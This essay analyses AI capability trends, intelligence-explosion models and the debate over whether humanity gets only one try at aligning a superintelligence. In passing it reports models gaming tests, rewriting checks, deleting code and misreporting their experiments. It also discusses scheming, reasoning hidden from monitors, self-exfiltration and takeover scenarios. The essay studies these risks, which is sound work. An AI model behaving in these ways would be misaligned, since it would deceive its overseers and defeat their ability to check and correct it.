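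AI models do much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that top Epoch's capability index.

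AI capabilities inside Anthropic seem to be advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a METR finding that Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This is evidence against Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, but not against the jump he predicts, because he expects it to come from a different method.

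It is less clear whether Anthropic's progress shows a steeper slope or a jump. The commenter dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fits quite well. METR rejects a jump with no change of slope. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

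### When one score shoots up

Scores on some individual tests have risen far more abruptly than the general trend. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize. The *Remote Labor Index* of Mazeika and colleagues (2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5 percent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

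Test scores can jump like this even when ability rises steadily. As a rough model, we can use the Elo formula and treat the test as the opponent. Suppose an AI starts 800 points below the test and gains 100 points a month.

| Month | AI's rating relative to the test | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% |
| 4 | −400 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | +400 | 91% |
| 16 | +800 | 99% |

The score barely moves for four months, then climbs from 9 to 91 percent in the next eight, although the AI improves at the same rate throughout. Researchers also tend to publish tests that current models fail, so a new test usually begins at the flat bottom of the curve. On this scale, the rise on the Remote Labor Index corresponds to about 575 points in 13 months, and the rise on ARC-AGI-3 to about 950 in eight. Both climbs are fast, but neither requires a discontinuity. Some systems also scored in between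 on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's table gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A score can jump even when the model hasn't changed. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, nearly 30 points higher than with the standard setup. The choice of measure can also create a jump, as it did with nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. In 1858, the telegraph was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of short messages. But it took about 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

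One useful ability sometimes advances faster than the others. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical gain in finding them was unclear. METR's tests of Mythos 5 two months later still suggested that progress in software work generally was roughly on trend. A seven-month lead is tiny by AI Impacts' standards, but it was enough to change how a company released its product.

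Averages can hide such changes. If an index gives equal weight to a hundred abilities, a model that goes from useless to 80 percent reliable at one of them raises the index by only 0.8 points. METR's time horizons also average over uneven results. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. But on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

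Even when every part of an AI system improves smoothly, the system can cross a threshold where it becomes reliable enough to use. Suppose a job has 200 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the job 13 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. An employer who needs an 80 percent success rate would have no use for the first two versions but might give the whole job to the third.

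The test score therefore doesn't show how much an improvement matters. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks may rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. For something like scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising the rate afterwards would matter less. The same could be true of an AI's ability to copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. A company that tracked only its average score might notice nothing unusual when a model first managed this.

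## AI that improves AI: very fast growth without a jump

Skill at AI research differs from other abilities a company might track because each gain in it can bring the next one sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Despite the name, it would not need a sudden jump, since a feedback loop could carry AI from human level to far beyond it within months and still pass through every level on the way.

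In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three such loops: AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or produces more chips. The software loop could be the fastest because it can run on chips a company already owns. Producing more chips depends on how quickly factories can build more factories.

### Ten doublings

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. If AIs do all the research, a simple model of the loop is

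growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*a* − *b*).

The constant *c* sets the starting pace, and *a* measures how much extra research effort helps. When *A* doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the useful research they do by 2^*a*. If they duplicate one another's work, *a* is below 1. The other exponent, *b*, measures how much harder new ideas become to find, since each doubling of *A* takes 2^*b* times as much research as the one before. Growth accelerates if *a* exceeds *b* and slows if *b* exceeds *a*.

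Suppose *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.6 and the first doubling takes four months. Each doubling then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next one takes only 0.87 as long. The second takes 3.5 months, the third takes 3.0, and the tenth takes just over one. All ten together take

4 × (1 − 0.87¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 23 months.

Without the acceleration they would take 40. By the end, software is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, but the curve never jumps. Efficiency passes through ten times and 500 times its starting level along the way.

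If the formula held forever, *A* would become infinite after 31 months. That can't happen, so something has to slow the growth before then, but we can't work out from the formula what it will be or when. Small changes in the exponents also greatly change the result. Here is the same calculation with other exponents, always with a first doubling of four months.

| *a* − *b* | Ten doublings take | The tenth alone takes |
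|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 81 months | 14 months |
| 0 | 40 months | 4 months |
| 0.2 | 23 months | 5 weeks |
| 0.5 | 13 months | 5 days |
| 1 | 8 months | 6 hours |

Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) describes a loop like the one in the last row. If computers double in speed every two years and the researchers themselves run on computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, assuming that ideas never get harder to find.

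If the first doubling takes one month instead of four, all the times in the table fall by three quarters, and the middle case takes less than six months.

### Waiting for chips, and for the world

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power as well as thought. If a company doubles its AI researchers without getting more chips, the extra researchers may end up waiting for the same machines. Suppose that useful research depends equally on thinking and on experiments, and that the computing power for experiments stays fixed. In the example above, *a* then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and *a* − *b* becomes −0.2. Ten doublings take 81 months, and the loop slows from the start.

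Better software would restore some of this, because it also reduces the compute each experiment needs. It would help least with ideas that show their value only in very large models, since a company can run few experiments of that size.

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who argued with Byrnes about jumps, made rough guesses about how much fully automated research would speed up AI progress. He thought OpenAI was using about half its computing power for experiments, and that a company with fully automated research might use three fifths, which is only 20 percent more for a far larger research staff. He gave AI researchers a fivefold advantage for thinking faster, threefold for working around the clock, twofold for better coordination and twofold for switching between cheaper and more capable models. These multiply to 60, but his middle estimate was that progress would become only about 20 times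 faster. In his more pessimistic case it would hardly speed up at all, because the AI researchers would be waiting for computing power.

Training time also slows the loop. A better method doesn't speed up research until a company has used it to make a better AI researcher or to run the existing ones with less compute. If a full training run takes two months, software can't double every five days by retraining from scratch.

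Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks a lack of things to practise on would be the more serious shortage. He argues that AIs get good at what they practise, and that a data centre offers no practice at most of what people do. There is plenty of text about negotiating with a militia or raising money for a company, but almost no step-by-step record of anyone doing either, so learning more from each example wouldn't help. Simulations wouldn't help either, because they would need to include preferences that people haven't yet revealed. An isolated AI would therefore get better at tests without becoming superintelligent. Reed expects it to do about as well in the real world as he does at the board game Twilight Imperium, where the strategy he has planned for weeks is useless about five minutes into a 12-hour game.

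This is a good reason to doubt that automated AI research would quickly produce an AI that is better than people at everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could take over. An AI can practise programming, hacking and AI research inside a data centre, and companies that sell access to their models can learn from what customers do with them. The result might be a system that is very good with computers but poor at politics. Whether it could take over would depend on how much of the takeover it could carry out by computer, and on whether it could learn to do the rest before anyone noticed.

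### Forecasts

Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He looked for clues in chess programs, economic growth and human evolution. Our ancestors' brains kept growing over millions of years, which he took as a sign that the returns had not fallen steeply. He also argued that the history of technology understates what AI that improves itself could do, because the researchers' brains stayed the same. That is a good point about the past, but it doesn't tell us how large the returns would be, and he presented that as an open problem.

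Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to put numbers on it. Their model starts when AI can do all AI research, and they ran it many times with three inputs drawn at random from ranges they found plausible:

- **Initial speed-up:** how much faster software improves once AI does the research. They used 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8.
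- **Returns to research:** roughly *a* ÷ *b* in the model above, so growth accelerates if it exceeds 1. Their range was 0.4 to 3.6.
- **Distance to the limit:** how much more efficient software can ever get. They used 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. The returns fall as software approaches the limit, so every explosion eventually ends.

They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means the recent yearly progress from better software and more hardware combined.

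The 60 percent figure depends only partly on a runaway loop. If software has supplied about half of recent AI progress, an eightfold speed-up in software progress would produce four years' worth of overall progress in one year, even without further acceleration. Ten years' worth in one year would take a steady 20-fold speed-up, or growth that kept accelerating.

The least certain input is the limit on software efficiency. Davidson interviewed people about how far software might surpass the human brain's efficiency, and he calls the resulting estimates especially speculative. He has since agreed with critics that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

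Will MacAskill's best guess is three to five years of progress in one. Greenblatt's scenario, in which software improves by five or six orders of magnitude in a year, is nearly the same if MacAskill is counting hardware and software together, as Davidson and Houlden do. Greenblatt estimated that the computing power used for training was growing about fourfold a year and that algorithms were improving three- to fivefold, for a combined 12- to 20-fold. At that rate, a gain of five or six orders of magnitude normally takes between four and five and a half years.

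Greenblatt's figure is 1.2 standard deviations of ability per tenfold increase in computing, so five or six orders of magnitude in a year would add six or seven standard deviations. That is more than the gap between a skilled Go player and a program far above the world champion. Such an AI would be much better than any human researcher, but nobody has shown that it could also defeat everyone else.

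### What AI researchers can do now

Companies already report using AI to help develop AI. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. Post-training turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Anthropic estimated in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. It added that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help.

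AI agents have done much worse in independent tests of whole research projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

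The agents' main weakness was judgment. They tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, concluded that the ideas didn't work, and presented this as a finding. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else, and they finished with time left and more than half the money unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

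Epoch AI ran a test with a more objective score, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a new training technique, which was compared with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither was open about this in its write-up. This matters for the feedback loop because AI saves people much less time if they have to check every result. The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still didn't match it.

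AI does far better when a computer can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how quickly a small language model can be trained. Some improvements of this kind are deeper than others. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives Muon as an example of a deeper one, a technique that came from original research and cut the training time in one public contest by 21 percent. If AI mostly finds the shallower improvements, it may use them up quickly, which means a high *b* in the model above.

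By November METR's own tests included tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, although the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of it. However, METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

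These findings fit together if AI does part of the research very quickly and people still do the rest. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI is then speeding up research by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times. Now suppose that AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the remainder at their usual speed. The speed-up is

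1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

A speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to AI doing 40 percent of the research work. At 90 percent, research would go ten times faster, and at 99 percent a hundred times, if there were enough chips. So even if AI's share rose steadily, research could accelerate very sharply as it approached 100 percent. But if choosing good questions and recognising dead ends make up a tenth of the work, and AI can't learn to do them, research would never go more than ten times faster.

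Handing more tasks to AI would speed up research even if each new idea were much harder to find than the last, so the acceleration at Anthropic doesn't show that *a* exceeds *b*. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or steeply falling returns that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and he quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's internal data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But Google's model card for Gemini 4 lists neither of the company's two warning thresholds for automated AI research as reached. The forecasting site FutureSearch estimates a chance of about 30 percent that a crossing will be reported by late 2027.

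The failed research projects are good evidence that AI couldn't run the whole loop in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about 2027, because progress has been so fast. Owen and Bye think recent models did far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

### A few days with each version

Suppose a company keeps a copy of its AI every time its software becomes 10 percent more efficient. Ten doublings of efficiency would produce about 73 versions, each only slightly better than the one before. Such a series of small steps is just what people who hope for gradual growth want.

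In the 23-month example, the company would have about 17 days with each version at the beginning and five days by the end. If *a* − *b* were 0.5, it would have about 18 hours with each of the last few versions.

Careful study takes much longer than that. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on their investigation. At one new version every five days, about 16 more would have appeared before they finished. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows a similar delay. In November, METR concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay of nearly four months probably did no harm. In the last four months of the 23-month example, software would become about eight times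 as efficient.

AI could help test its successors, and this testing would get faster as AI did. But people would need to trust the AI doing the testing, and Epoch's models had just misled the researchers who were checking their work. Some kinds of learning are also slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. For example, a company that wants to know how a model behaves over six months of ordinary use has to wait six months.

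Unless the company deliberately slows down, fast but gradual progress could produce dozens of intermediate systems and still leave people little chance to learn from most of them. It might be better to study one version thoroughly, but what people learned from version 40 might no longer be true of version 73.

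## Whether there is only one try, even if growth is gradual

Yudkowsky and Soares expect lessons from earlier versions of an AI to become unreliable when it is first able to take over. Much of the debate about this has been over whether the story in their book needs a jump in capability to reach that point.

### Sable's night of thinking

In the story, a company called Galvanic discovers that a model thinks better when it runs on many chips in parallel. The engineers leave a model called Sable working on hard maths problems overnight, for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. Sable reasons in an internal code that people can't easily read. During the night it realises that it wants new skills, changes its own weights to acquire them, and finds a way around the training that should have kept it from escaping. The theft of its weights and the pandemic come later.

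Clara Collier thinks this is a jump. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between a village idiot's level and Einstein's, and Collier points out in her review that real AI has spent plenty of time there. Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He says the story limits Sable's self-improvement until people have lost control, to show that the danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

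Collier conceded in reply that she had stated her claim in its most extreme form and that this wasn't accurate. She still holds the narrower claim that the story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier systems. Overnight, Sable gains a new ability and a new desire to escape, and it takes over the world within months. The blogger Scott Alexander, who recommends the book, reads it the same way. He says he has argued with Yudkowsky and Soares about this before and still doesn't really understand why they expect such a jump.

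One commenter answered Collier that the change is only a matter of degree, because Sable has always tried solutions until one worked and can now try more of them. Some Claude models had already rewritten tests to cheat at programming tasks. Another commenter pointed out that earlier versions of Sable had thought about avoiding retraining and fallen into traps that Galvanic set for them. On this reading, the night in the story combines three engineering advances, about as many as separated GPT-4 from OpenAI's later reasoning models. The story is then somewhat stranger than the most likely future but involves no magic.

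Collier thinks this defence undermines the book's conclusion. If Sable's behaviour is a stronger form of what companies have already seen in Claude and ChatGPT, then studying those models should help to contain Sable. If studying them wouldn't help, Sable must differ from them in some important way.

Some arithmetic shows how both sides can be right about the same sixteen hours. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole night takes

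200,000 × 57,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is less than 1 percent of the roughly 10²⁷ operations in today's largest training runs. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes a similar point in the discussion of his review, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He doesn't believe that one small extra step of training would suddenly make a model misaligned.

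But the chips could do almost 1,500 years of thinking by morning, since they could run 800,000 copies at Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second for one copy. A model that never found a way to escape in ten-hour tests might find one in that time, even if its weights barely changed. The story therefore contains a jump in how much thinking Sable does, though Sable itself changes little, and a careless company could produce such a jump without any breakthrough. Galvanic could have avoided it by raising the thinking time tenfold at a time and checking the results, which would have taken about six stages starting from a ten-hour test.

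Safeguards can also fail abruptly even when capability barely changes. Another commenter on Harms's essay imagines a humourless overseer supervising an honest model. When the model learns sarcasm, its words look the same but mean something else, and the overseer doesn't notice. In the book, Sable's thoughts similarly drift into concepts that Galvanic's monitoring tools can't follow. The commenter points out that an update could hide a model's reasoning from its overseers in this way without making the model any cleverer.

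### The Riemann hypothesis

The story puts the Riemann hypothesis within Sable's reach. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Williams asks whether the result is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI."

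The proof shows that AI can help to reach this level of mathematics without immediately taking over the world. Anyone who had treated a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the point of no return would have placed that point too early, at least for an AI working with a human. The result was abrupt only because a conjecture is either proved or not, and progress toward it looked gradual, since AI had been solving lesser open problems for months.

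It shows less about whether Sable is realistic. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Sable, by contrast, works alone, and it is also dangerous because of other abilities, such as deliberately improving itself and carrying out a long plan against opposition. Real AI has become much better at mathematics than at open-ended research, which fits Barak's view that AI will pass human level in different skills at different times.

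Lean can also verify a proof that nobody has read, so Alpöge didn't have to trust Claude. AI safety has no comparable way to verify what a model would do if it had the chance to seize power.

### Before and After

Yudkowsky (2022) had already stated the central claim in *AGI Ruin*, that failing on "the first really dangerous try" is fatal, without mentioning a jump. The 2025 book divides AI development at that point into Before and After. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. The critical try is the first time such an AI runs. Steven Adler, in his review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says aligning a superintelligence may be a "one-strike-and-you're-out" kind of science, because a failed experiment would leave no colleagues alive to learn from it.

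Engineers normally make things safe by learning from failure. They crash test cars, and when a bridge falls down they build the next one differently. People can do the same with AI before it is able to take over, but after that point the failure removes the people who would have corrected it. Yudkowsky complains that readers keep mistaking this for a claim about fast takeoff or about a single dominant AI. He writes, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

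The book's online supplement illustrates this with a coworker called Bob. Suppose you are considering making Bob dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. The test isn't very informative, because you would expect good behaviour from Bob whether he was honest or just sensible enough to hide his dishonesty. The townspeople are watching, and they can beat him up or refuse him the real job. He also can't do anything in the town that resembles ordering the army to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election.

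Developers could try to make the test more realistic by reading the AI's internal states, or by feeding it false information until it believed that it could take over. In the supplement's response, reproduced in the discussion under Barak's review, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might work if somebody had a good enough theory of how the AI thinks. But they argue that the theory would have to predict how the AI behaves when it actually could take over, and nobody could check that prediction safely. The theory would also have to stay correct as the AI became much smarter or designed successors that thought differently.

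Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a first attempt can succeed, as it did for some space probes sent to places where nobody could repair them. They attribute these successes to strong theories and robust tools, which they say AI research clearly doesn't have.

The Bob example is persuasive because it gives Bob a reason to behave differently in the two jobs. A reply in the same discussion points out that a new environment isn't enough by itself to predict failure. A machine built in America usually works in Australia. Every product meets conditions that its designers didn't test, and most of those differences don't matter, so one has to argue that this one does. The opportunity to take power obviously matters for an AI that already wants it, but for an AI that doesn't, it may matter no more than the move to Australia. So the example shows why good behaviour in the town is weak evidence about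 Bob, but it doesn't show that Bob is bad.

The book also compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top rung explodes and kills everybody, and no one knows which rung is the top. Barak answers that experience with AI so far gives no support to this picture. It gives very little evidence against it, either. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the ladder is explosive, and that if it is, the top is equally likely to be any rung from 1 to 100. After 20 safe rungs, the chance that it is explosive has fallen only to

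(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 percent.

The risk on the next rung has even gone up slightly, from 0.50 to 0.56 percent, because fewer rungs remain on which the explosion could happen. Climbing safely so far is reassuring only if warning signs tend to appear before a disaster. Barak's actual view is that they do tend to appear with AI, and his best arguments support this view.

### Many Bobs

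Paul Christiano (2022) answered the one-try argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, three years before the book came out. He says that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because researchers can build small models that fail in the relevant ways, work toward standards for understanding AI systems that they can't yet meet, and use trial and error as other sciences do.

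Christiano still thinks humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm. He also agrees that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so they may not be forced to solve it until too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder scientifically.

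He also doubts that the step from Before to After would have to be large. Developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, rather than aligning a stupid system and hoping that the result holds for a brilliant one. He thinks training would also weed out AIs that hide what they can do, because it rewards impressive work. So before an AI can build molecular machines, people should have seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive.

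Barak turns Yudkowsky and Soares's example into a gradual one. He says there will be many generations of Bob. Today's Bobs do short programming jobs. Later ones will do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager with a team of other Bobs. One might eventually become the real mayor of a town and then govern a province. Barak writes this as a sequence of models M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each a little more capable and more widely used than the last. People then only have to apply what they learned from each model to the next, rather than go directly from a chatbot that gave away a drug recipe to an AI that could conquer the world.

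This sequence would end in a surprise only if every misaligned Bob hid its misalignment perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Suppose a series of models faces 1,000 occasions on which a bad intention might show. If the models conceal it 99 percent of the time, the chance that it never shows is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If they conceal it 99.99 percent of the time, the chance is 90 percent. These figures treat the occasions as independent, which favors Barak's argument, because an AI that understood why it should hide its intentions could succeed on every occasion for the same reason.

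Barak says that if humanity loses, it will have "had many shots and missed them all." He expects the harm from AI to grow roughly exponentially and to become obvious long before anything kills everyone. But he also thinks AI might become less safe over time, and that companies might explain away the failures they see.

An objection in the same discussion is that current safety methods make failures less frequent without limiting how bad they can be. The chance of a catastrophe could then grow gradually even if its severity does not. For example, four releases of increasingly capable AI might have chances of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of causing a catastrophe. There would be about a 99 percent chance of no catastrophe before the fourth release, so someone who judged the risk by past catastrophes would probably not see it rising.

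AI failures so far have come in many sizes, which supports Barak. Models have cheated on tests, deleted people's code and misreported their own experiments, and developers have learned something from each. But these are mostly failures by AIs that didn't hide them well. The objection concerns AIs that do hide their failures well, and nobody can infer how many of those there are from the failures that were visible.

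### What would stay invisible?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made the most useful challenge to the one-try argument. His *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) recommends the book but rejects its thesis, partly because he expects the path to superintelligence to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (2025), a LessWrong question that collects such objections, quotes his side of an argument with Yudkowsky. Shlegeris takes Yudkowsky to be saying that, however gradual progress is, there are "crucial phenomena that wouldn't have been observed on weaker models". He says that assessing this claim requires asking whether people would have found the phenomena in weaker models if they had looked harder.

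Yudkowsky, Soares, Harms and the commenters together suggest at least four things that might appear late.

| What weaker models might not show | Why not | How researchers could look for it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| A decision to take power | They have never had a real opportunity | Give models real but limited power, or convince them that they have more than they do |
| Heavy investment in scheming | It wouldn't yet get them anything | Train small models in settings where scheming pays |
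| Thoughts that monitors can't follow | They still reason in something close to English | Test monitors on models that people have deliberately trained to think in other forms |
| A small error in the goals that matters only with great power | With little power, the AI mostly does helpful things | Nobody has a good test, because the behaviour is the same until the power arrives |

The first three rows count against the strongest version of the one-try argument, because in each case researchers can deliberately produce something like the late phenomenon early, in a system too weak to do much harm. Yudkowsky had argued that if an AI deliberately looks more aligned than it is, people won't see its other problems. Christiano replies that people can study this deception in advance, and that if they solve it they can see the other problems. Barak and his colleagues at OpenAI have observed some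 tendency to scheme in existing models and worked on ways to reduce it.

An artificial version may be misleading, because a small model that researchers trained to scheme could work quite differently from a large one that began scheming by itself. Training against scheming might also leave a model that schemes more carefully, and tests would show an improvement whether the model had stopped scheming or had only become better at hiding it.

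The fourth row is harder. One commenter on Barak's review describes two models whose goals are equally close to human ones. The weaker model can't take over the world, so it pursues its goals by doing vaguely useful things. The stronger one can, and it finds that it would achieve slightly more by rearranging the world without us. The alignment method carried over perfectly, with the same small error, and people still die. The similarity between consecutive models doesn't help here, because the stronger model's goals need to be closer to ours for it to be safe. Whether small errors in an AI's goals would have such extreme results is a separate question, and Barak hopes that developers will have learned by then to make an AI that follows instructions and accepts correction even when its other goals aren't quite right.

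Commenters on the LessWrong question also argued about the 1986 Challenger disaster. Rubber seals in one of the space shuttle's boosters got too cold before launch and failed to hold back hot gas. One commenter uses the disaster to show that safety can be all or nothing, because the seals either worked or they didn't. But for years, earlier shuttles had come back with damaged seals, the worst damage had followed the coldest launch up to that point, and engineers had asked to postpone Challenger's flight. A sudden catastrophe after years of warning signs is closer to Barak's prediction than to Yudkowsky's, but it isn't very reassuring, because the crew still died.

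### Insufficient rather than irrelevant

Collier wrote that, on Yudkowsky's view, existing AIs are so different from a superintelligence that work on them is irrelevant. Harms thinks this misstates the position. He says work on today's AI is insufficient because the problem is very hard and people can't learn from many of the most informative failures. Experience with weaker systems gives them practice on related and probably easier goals, but not a second attempt at the real one.

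He compares the situation to a killer asteroid that astronomers have noticed so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. We already have spacecraft, and everything we know about flying them is relevant. But that knowledge doesn't give us a second attempt, because the effects of missing would be global, lethal and irreversible.

Harms is right about this, and Collier's claim that gradual progress means "more than one shot at the goal" is wrong if the goal is a superintelligence that could take over. Gradual progress gives people more practice beforehand, but they still get only one try at building that superintelligence.

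But his answer also means giving up the near certainty. If earlier work is relevant, whether it is enough depends on how much of it people do and how well it carries over. Harms more or less accepts this, and agrees that the book doesn't prove that building a superintelligence would certainly kill us. He says it may be easy to predict that a godlike AI with bad goals would defeat us, but not to predict the state of alignment science on the day somebody builds one. Collier would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of death is unacceptably high. She thinks gradual progress gives a strong reason to believe we *might* be fine, and that the book had to rule this out and didn't.

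Let *h* be the chance that methods that worked on the last AI people could safely get wrong will fail on the first one they can't. The one-try argument shows that nobody can correct that failure, but it doesn't establish how large *h* is. If *h* is 2 percent, humanity would be taking a terrible gamble but would probably win it. If *h* is 95 percent, the book's title is about right. The more alike the two systems are, the lower *h* should be.

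The Moon landing shows how small the gap between practice and the real attempt can be. Nobody had landed people on the Moon before Apollo 11, and the crew couldn't have tried again after a crash. But two months earlier, Apollo 10 had flown the same kind of lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface, so very little about the first landing was new. Similarly, in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. That was good practice for deflecting a dangerous asteroid, because an asteroid doesn't behave differently when it is heading for Earth.

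Harms's comparison is too favorable to the optimists. Both how the AI thinks and what it could get away with change between the last safe system and the first dangerous one. Gradual growth in capability can make the change in thinking as small as anyone likes, but it doesn't limit the change in opportunity. For example, a government that gives an existing model control of its weapons may move it from Before to After without changing its weights. The model is the same one that people tested, but it now has options that it never had in the tests.

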